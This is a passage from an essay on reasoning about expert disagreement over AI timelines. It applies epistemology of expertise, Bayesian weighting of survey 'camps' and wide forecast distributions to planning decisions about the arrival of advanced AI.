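Most readers know something else, because they have seen the news since the 2023 survey. Elga has a rule for this as well. Someone who trusts the local weather forecaster completely has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster, who doesn't know, gives a 5% chance of rain. The cloud-seeder shouldn't adopt that figure, but should try to work out what the forecaster would say after hearing about the seeding:

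my probability of rain = the forecaster's probability of rain, given what only I know

Respondents to the 2023 survey did not know, among other things, that AI would solve the Navier–Stokes problem and help prove the Riemann hypothesis, or that METR would find evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Nobody asked them what they would forecast if they knew. They expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to come before AI could solve a famous open problem, so many would probably have brought their HLMI dates forward. Others might instead have decided that such problems were easier for AI than they had thought.

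### Five ways to judge an expert

An outsider who reads two conflicting forecasts can still look for signs of which forecaster is more trustworthy. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers how a *novice* might do this, meaning someone with no opinion on the subject that they trust enough to use in judging the experts. It lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other experts' appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

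Novices can't easily judge experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that only someone with the relevant expertise can check them. They can still watch how experts debate. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a practised debater can give the same impression. A central premise in the debate over AI timelines is how much more efficiently AI could learn to use a fixed supply of chips, which few readers can assess. The survey doesn't help, because its published forecasts don't include the reasoning behind them. The people who publish arguments have chosen to write about the future of AI, so they may not be typical.

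Credentials show that established experts think someone has mastered the methods and basic facts of a field. A paper at a leading machine-learning conference is a good credential for AI research, but it doesn't show that a researcher can predict when AI milestones will arrive. The closest thing to a credential in forecasting is the title of superforecaster, which people earn by forecasting questions that resolve much sooner than those about AI timelines.

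Interests can bias even sincere experts. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This kind of evidence is most useful when only one side has something to gain, but in AI several sides do. A company that needs investors benefits if its products seem close to transforming the economy, and an organisation that works on AI risk can raise money more easily if the danger seems near. A professor whose own approach competes with language models has a reason to hope that they will stall. Having an interest also doesn't make a forecast wrong. AI company leaders slightly overestimated recent progress, but superforecasters and the public, who mostly had less at stake, underestimated it.

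Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Anyone in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130 will be able to see whether an astronomer was right to predict a solar eclipse there, even if they couldn't have calculated it themselves. An astronomer who keeps getting eclipses right earns the trust of people who know no astronomy. Forecasts of HLMI can't provide a record like this, and the record for smaller milestones hasn't favoured either early or late dates.

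These four kinds of evidence help a reader discount some individual forecasters, such as one with an obvious financial interest and a poor record, but they don't show whether forecasters who expect HLMI early or those who expect it late are right. Using the evidence well also takes some expertise, because a reader has to know which past forecasts were difficult and which rebuttals were good. The remaining kind of evidence is the number of experts on each side.

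### When ten opinions count as one

Suppose that a reader considers HLMI by 2040 as likely as not, and then hears that an expert predicts it. By Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply the odds by

P(expert predicts it | it is true) / P(expert predicts it | it is false)

If the expert is twice as likely to make the prediction when it is true, the odds go from even to 2 to 1. When a second expert agrees, Goldman shows that the odds should change by

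P(second predicts it | first does, and it is true) / P(second predicts it | first does, and it is false)

If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the probability that they agree is 100% if the prediction is true and 100% if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the second opinion adds no evidence. The same is true if the second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time in both cases.

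The difference grows quickly with more people. In each row of this table, ten experts all predict HLMI by 2040:

| How the other nine form their opinions | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| They repeat the first expert | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Each is 1.1 times as likely to agree if the prediction is true | 4.7 to 1 | 83% |
| Each is as informative as the first, and independent | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

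The ten experts in the middle row think for themselves to some extent, but their forecasts together provide little more evidence than those of two independent experts.

For this reason Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a certain distinction about truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that so many people had independently reached the same view as their teachers. Even if two researchers don't influence each other, their agreement is only one piece of evidence if they would always draw the same conclusion from the same chart.

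Elga thinks that if 99 peers have independently reached a different answer from yours, their opinion should far outweigh your own. Kelly agrees when the number of independent peers is large enough, but AI researchers read many of the same papers, so they are far from independent. They disagree too widely to all be copying one source, but those who share a view may still have got it from the same few places.

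The number of experts who hold a view is a poor measure of the evidence for it. Three hundred researchers who expect HLMI by 2030 because of one widely read trend could provide less evidence than five sceptics who have each studied a different obstacle. Equally, hundreds of sceptics repeating an old objection could provide less evidence than a few forecasters who have built separate models. Goldman argues that a novice can give weight to numbers only with some reason to believe that the experts would have noticed one another's mistakes. Researchers provide that reason when they test a colleague's trend against new data, but not when they have only seen the chart.

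### Are AI researchers experts on dates?

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Knowing more than most people isn't enough, because everyone might know very little. AI researchers easily meet this standard for questions about how to train a model, but it is much less clear whether they meet it for predicting when machines will be able to do all human work.

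Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents may lack general forecasting skills and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. When HLMI arrives depends partly on investment, chip production and government intervention, and a researcher who designs better training methods may know no more about these than a well-informed journalist.

Goldman also separates a field's main questions from questions about the state of the evidence. Someone who knows what the evidence is and how leading researchers interpret it is an expert in a weaker sense. AI researchers are more plausibly experts on timelines in this sense, since they know what current systems fail at and which results surprised the field. But those who have barely thought about HLMI may not be experts even in this sense.

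Katja Grace, who leads the survey, makes the best case for considering the forecasts anyway. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already relying on a guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are highly reliable, and thinks they are often a better reason to urgently study the question further than to act on the exact numbers.

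Grace also points out that the survey can correct false beliefs about researchers. People used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried about it causing human extinction, and the survey disproves that even if every respondent is a terrible forecaster. It can also refute a claim that experts agree HLMI is far away, without showing when HLMI will come.

Disagreement may be evidence that AI researchers aren't experts on timelines. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) sets out a general version of this argument. If two people are equally likely to be wrong and they disagree, neither has good reason to prefer their own belief, so neither has knowledge. If expertise requires knowledge, a field full of such disagreements has no experts.

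Experts can be unsure without lacking expertise. The statisticians at a casino can't say where a roulette ball will land, but they all give the same odds. AI researchers don't: asked in the 2023 survey for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, at least 15% of respondents answered 75% or more, and at least another 15% answered 4% or less. Different private information could also lead experts to different odds, but these researchers share most of the relevant evidence. So publishing AI research probably isn't enough to make someone's timeline forecasts reliable. The effect of wording is even stronger evidence of this, since groups assigned at random to nearly equivalent questions gave averages decades apart.

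Lackey discusses two replies. The first is that researchers might agree about the evidence and about which arguments matter, even if they disagree about the answer. The second is that one side might be right, and its members could be reliably giving correct answers despite the controversy. Both are possible for AI timelines. But Lackey notes that disagreement also prevents outsiders from telling who the reliable people are. The survey's respondents could include a few hundred excellent forecasters whom no reader could identify.

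How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from an expert. Some philosophers think that an expert's word should replace a novice's own reasoning entirely. Lackey describes an experiment that they use as support. A light flashes green 75% of the time, and the task is to predict each flash. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green only about 75% of the time, which makes them right on about

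0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of flashes. In the same way, someone who knows that an expert is right more often than they are will do worse by sometimes overruling the expert. But this works only when the expert's superior accuracy is already known, and nobody has shown such accuracy for HLMI dates. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers. A reader can then give a researcher's date some weight alongside other evidence, without having to decide which of two conflicting authorities to obey.

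### Four ways to respond

In terms of Goldman's ratio, a reader is justified in disregarding the survey if researchers would be about as likely to answer "20 years" when HLMI is 10 years away as when it is 60 years away. This suspicion has some support, since more than a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, some of them from the field's early decades, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and the median answer in 2023 was again 20 years. But ESPAI's average wait fell from 37 years to 24 after a year of rapid progress, so the answers do respond to events. Someone who already knows the researchers' evidence may learn little more from their dates. A reader who knows less and ignores the survey, however, has to rely on a personal guess, which is probably just as sensitive to wording.

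Siding with the best-supported camp requires an ability to tell which camp that is. Kelly's view favours this for someone who has studied the evidence and read it well. For a novice, the risk is that the best-supported camp turns out to be the one with the best writers. Even a reader with good judgment should rarely side with one camp completely. Someone who has 70% confidence in Kokotajlo's view of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and 30% in Erdil's, and treats their forecasts as exactly 50% and 20%, should arrive at

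0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%

Adopting the full 50% would mean treating Erdil's view as if it had no chance of being right.

Other readers may refuse to give a precise probability. Christensen mentions in a footnote that when evidence is too thin to single out one number, most philosophers favour using a set of probability functions. The chance of an event is then a range, called an *imprecise probability*. This differs from a wide distribution over dates, which still gives one exact chance for each year. A reader could use the middle 70% of the 2023 answers and say that the chance of HLMI by 2043 is between 4% and 75%. Using a range avoids confusing ignorance with the 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads.

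A reader who accepts a range of probabilities can have trouble deciding how to act. Suppose a precaution costs $10,000 and would prevent a loss of $100,000 if HLMI arrives by 2043. For someone who cares only about the average result, it is worth buying if the chance of HLMI by then is above 10%. The range from 4% to 75% includes chances above and below 10%, so it doesn't settle the decision. The reader needs a further rule, such as preparing for the highest chance in the range, and that rule is as open to dispute as a single probability would be.

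The ends of the range are arbitrary too. Including every respondent would probably widen it to 0–100%, and then no ordinary evidence could change it. Evidence that doubles the odds moves a range of 4–75% up to about 8–86%, but it leaves 0% and 100% where they are. An imprecise probability describes weak evidence honestly, but it is often a poor basis for a decision.

The remaining option is to adopt a wide distribution, with some probability on early, middle and late dates. This assumes that researchers' opinions carry some information, that nobody can reliably pick out the best of them, and that it is acceptable to assign a single probability to each year. For someone who knows little beyond the survey, these assumptions are easier to accept than those behind the other three responses. The equal weight view and Kelly's concession about outsiders also support this option. But a wide distribution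 can still be badly wrong if most researchers share a mistake, and copying the spread of the 2023 answers would ignore everything that has happened since.

Disagreement alone also can't justify moving a forecast towards any particular date. Suppose you calculate $43 for your share of the bill and then hear that somebody at the table got a different answer, but not what it was. You should be less sure of $43, but you have no reason to prefer $45 to $41. Similarly, a reader who expects HLMI around 2045 and learns only that researchers disagree has no reason to switch to 2035 or 2060. To justify a switch, the reader would need to know what the other forecasts are and have some reason to trust them.

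This objection is correct, but becoming less sure can still change what a reader should do. A reader who was nearly certain that HLMI would arrive between 2040 and 2050 and loses confidence has to put more probability on other years, including the next five. That may be enough to make some precautions worthwhile, even though 2045 is still the reader's best guess. The reader also has to put more probability on HLMI not arriving this century, so the disagreement doesn't support early forecasts over late ones.

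## How wide a reader's own forecast should be

A reader who takes researchers' disagreement seriously still has to put numbers on their own forecast. The example below does this for one year, 2048. It is only an illustration, since a careful reader could dispute every input.

### One forecast in numbers

The median and quartiles that Adamczewski calculated for 2048 can be simplified into three camps. The early camp, a quarter of respondents, gives full automation by then a 60% chance. The middle camp, half of them, says 20%, and the late camp, the remaining quarter, says 1%. An outsider who can't tell which camp is right could weight them by size:

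0.25 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.25 × 1% ≈ 25%

This figure is slightly low as a summary of the survey, because 60% is the lowest answer in the top quarter rather than a typical answer in that group. If the early camp's figure were 80%, the result would be 30%.

Now take a reader whose own view was 70%. If she trusts the survey about as much as her own judgment, she gives each half the weight:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 25% ≈ 48%

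Another reader, who began at 10%, would arrive at about 18% in the same way. The two readers started 60 percentage points apart and would end 30 apart, because each still gives half the weight to their original forecast.

### Bringing an old survey up to date

The three camps' figures date from October 2023, while the reader's 70% presumably reflects everything she has heard since. The 2024 edition of the survey also became outdated quickly. Todd reports that its median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind, but AI solved one 21 months after the survey.

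A reader can use Bayes' rule to update the weight on each camp by estimating how likely recent progress would have been if that camp's view of AI were correct. Only the ratios between these likelihoods affect the new weights. Suppose the progress was four times as likely on the early view as on the late one, and twice as likely on the middle view as on the late one.

| Camp | Chance by 2048 | Old weight | Likelihood | Weight × likelihood | New weight |
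|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 25% | 4 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Late | 1% | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 11% |

The new weights raise the survey's 25% to about 36% and the first reader's 48% to 53%. She should keep her own 70% unchanged, because raising it too would count the same news twice.

This calculation changes how much the reader trusts each camp but keeps each camp's forecast fixed, whereas real researchers would change theirs too. If each camp also doubled its odds, the camps' forecasts would become 75%, 33% and 2%, and the combined forecast would be 48% instead of 36%. Forecasts should fall as time passes without automation, though this effect is smaller. If the early camp had put 10% on automation by the end of 2026, and it hasn't happened by then, the camp's 60% should fall to (60 − 10) / (100 − 10) ≈ 56%.

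### Where the likelihoods come from

Choosing 4, 2 and 1 is harder than doing the arithmetic. Respondents didn't record how likely they thought the events of 2026 were, so the reader has to guess what each camp would have predicted when she already knows what happened.

People who forecast early dates were surprised too. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. An event that every camp thought unlikely can still be evidence for one of them. If the early camp would have said 8%, the middle camp 4% and the late camp 2%, their probabilities are still in the ratio 4:2:1. If all three would have said 7%, the proof shouldn't change the weight a reader gives each camp.

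The answer also depends on why the late camp expects a long wait. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations should cause serious doubt in someone who thinks language models can't produce new ideas, but much less in someone who expects AI to take a long time to do the work of plumbers and surgeons.

AI's economic effects so far are also little help in choosing between sceptics' and optimists' forecasts. Forecasters who underestimated AI's technical progress mostly got its economic effects right, since, as Todd notes, they expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now. A sceptic could fairly cite that result, but Todd expected the same while being more optimistic about AI than most.

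When several new successes come from one improvement in the underlying models, multiplying by 4, 2 and 1 again for each success overcounts the evidence.

| Likelihoods (early, middle, late) | Combined camps | Reader who began at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 (recent events favor the late camp) | 16% | 43% |
| 1, 1, 1 (no update) | 25% | 48% |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 36% | 53% |
| 16, 4, 1 (the same ratios counted twice) | 45% | 57% |

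### Other defensible weights

For this reader, the weight she gives her own opinion matters more than the likelihoods do:

| Weight on her own 70% | Survey at 25% | Survey at 36% |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 36% | 44% |
| One half | 48% | 53% |
| Three quarters | 59% | 61% |

The camps' starting weights are also debatable. Giving half the weight to the early camp and a quarter to each of the others raises the original 25% to 35%, while giving half to the late camp lowers it to about 20%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the policy research organisation RAND, notes that no empirical basis exists for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters.

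So the reader's forecast is somewhere between about 36% and 61%, and adding decimal places won't help her. Whether that range is narrow enough depends on the decision. A precaution worth taking whenever the chance exceeds 10% is worth taking anywhere in the range. If a decision depends on whether the chance is above 50%, the weights deserve more thought.

### How wide is wide

A forecast for one year doesn't show how probability should be spread over all the others. The earlier estimate for HLMI, a total standard deviation of about 1.31 in logarithms of years, gives a rough guide. On a bell curve, the 10% and 90% points are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the wait at 90% is

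e^(2.56 × 1.31) ≈ 29

times the wait at 10%. With a median of 20 years, the 80% range in between would run from about 4 years to a little over 100.

Some people who have thought hard about the question publish forecasts about this wide, though such a range may look absurd. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for "transformative AI" and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, a factor of 33. He uses the term to mean roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Ord also describes a forecast that Kokotajlo had published for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Its median was much earlier, 2030, but it was similarly uncertain, with an 80% range from about 1 year to more than 25.

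This is only weak evidence that a factor of about 30 is correct, because Ord had seen the survey and Kokotajlo's forecast, and he cites expert disagreement as a reason for a wide distribution. Still, anyone whose range is much narrower should be able to name the evidence that the others lack.

### Plans that take ten years

This table shows how much a wider forecast raises the chances of early and late arrival. Both forecasts have a median of 20 years and are bell-shaped in the logarithm of the wait:

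| Forecast | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | After more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (standard deviation 0.5) | 0.3% | 8% | 3% |
| Wide (standard deviation 1.31) | 15% | 30% | 24% |

For someone starting a ten-year project, the relevant number is the chance of arrival within ten years, which is nearly four times as high on the wide forecast as on the narrow one. The median of 20 years could lead them to think they have plenty of time.

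The raw survey answers show the same thing. Among 2023 respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the average HLMI curve took 34 years to reach 50%. Yet the average probability they gave for HLMI within ten years was 18%, according to Adamczewski's tables, and at least 15% of them put it at 50% or more.

A 30% chance of finishing too late is seldom a reason to give up a project. If the ten-year project would be worthless after AI arrives, its expected value is 70% of what it would otherwise be. A two-year project keeps about 96%, so the longer one is still better if it would do at least 1.4 times as much good. Ord makes this argument about writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. He adds that work on AI safety may count for more now, while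 few people do it, and that this advantage can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

A project that will mature in 2035 also shouldn't depend on today's leading companies and governments, since, as Ord points out, both may have changed by then.

### What can wait for better information

Waiting for more information makes sense when it will come in time to use. Suppose a government could spend $100 million on a system to support people who lose their jobs. The system would take five years to build and would prevent $1 billion of harm if it were ready when automation arrives. Officials consider waiting three years to see how AI develops.

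The wide forecast gives about a 10% chance that automation arrives between five and eight years from now, when a system started today would be ready and a delayed one would not. The expected cost of the delay is therefore about $100 million. Waiting could save at most the same amount, and only if the government learned that it could safely cancel the system. On the narrow forecast, the expected cost of the delay is about $30 million, so waiting might be sensible.

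The RAND report similarly separates policies that can wait from those that can't. Payments to displaced workers can wait until unemployment rises, but the laws and offices needed to make them can't, because they take years to set up. Security testing has to be in place before a dangerous system exists. The report also recommends watching for signs that call for a new assessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research.

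The report acknowledges a difficulty with this, which is that AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. A government that plans to act on a later sign needs to decide beforehand who will act and with what money, or it may keep waiting even after the sign appears.

RAND also gives the case against preparing too eagerly. Early regulation can favor large companies that can afford to comply, and money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Almost any spending looks justified if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. These are good reasons to start with cheap measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, but weaker reasons to postpone everything.

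### Four errors

People tend to treat a forecast's median, or any year it names, as a deadline. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had to add a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year and its median can be far apart. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord describes, the most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. In a forum discussion of *broad timelines*, Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

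Disagreement among experts doesn't prove that AI is far off. By Bayes' rule, it favors a late date only if experts disagree more when the event is far away. They may well agree in the last few weeks, but LEAP's experts still disagreed widely about the Millennium problems about a year before AI solved one.

It is a mistake to pick one forecast and ignore the rest. A minister who hears that credible experts expect anything from five years to a century may choose whichever date is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. In the three-camp example, choosing the late camp means planning for a 1% chance instead of 25%. A person who spends their retirement savings because one forecaster expects superintelligence in 2027 is also treating a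 possibility as a fact.

Giving every date equal probability is not neutral, because the result depends entirely on where the list of dates ends. If the probability is spread evenly over the 30 years from 2027, the chance of automation by 2048 is 73%. Over 100 years it is 22%, and over 1,000 years it is 2%. An even spread also ignores what is known about AI. A wide forecast can still have a peak. Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts both peak fairly early and then decline slowly.

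### Relying on one's own model

In the discussion of *broad timelines*, one commenter accepts that forecasts should be wide but doesn't think other people's forecasts should matter much. This person gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Deferring to other experts makes the forecast only slightly wider and later, and also adds some probability to very early dates. The commenter concludes that most people should concentrate on short timelines because fewer people are working on them, the risks are greater, and work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AI comes late.

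Recent progress partly supports this. It has been faster than most groups expected, so a well-informed optimist who moved their forecast halfway towards the average in 2025 would mostly have made it worse.

But detailed models have also missed by a lot, so even the best available model may need a wider range than it produces. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for their work. By November, Lifland and colleagues had changed the group's forecasts again because METR's findings at Anthropic surprised them.

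The commenter also admits that their "own" view comes from talking to many people, so they had already deferred to others a good deal before they began to count. Someone who has built a model, tested it against results and argued about it with critics can reasonably give it most of the weight, but even half is generous for a 70% that comes from a month of headlines.

Whether to work on short timelines depends on more than how likely they are. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, recommends multiplying each scenario's probability by the good one could do in it. It estimates that preventing AI from seizing control would be worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does by 2027, because society would have had longer to prepare for other problems. A donor who thinks the 2035 scenario twice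 as likely should therefore favor work aimed at 2027 only if it would reduce the risk of AI seizing control by 2.6 to 3 times as much as work aimed at 2035.

According to the note, experienced researchers who can start immediately should plausibly concentrate on early dates, but donors should favor later ones because new organisations need time to spend money well. The note adds that some work for later scenarios has to begin now. Either group can use a test from Mowshowitz, who takes arrival in 2027 much more seriously than most people do. He considers a plan bad if it assumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027 or if it has no fallback for a longer wait.
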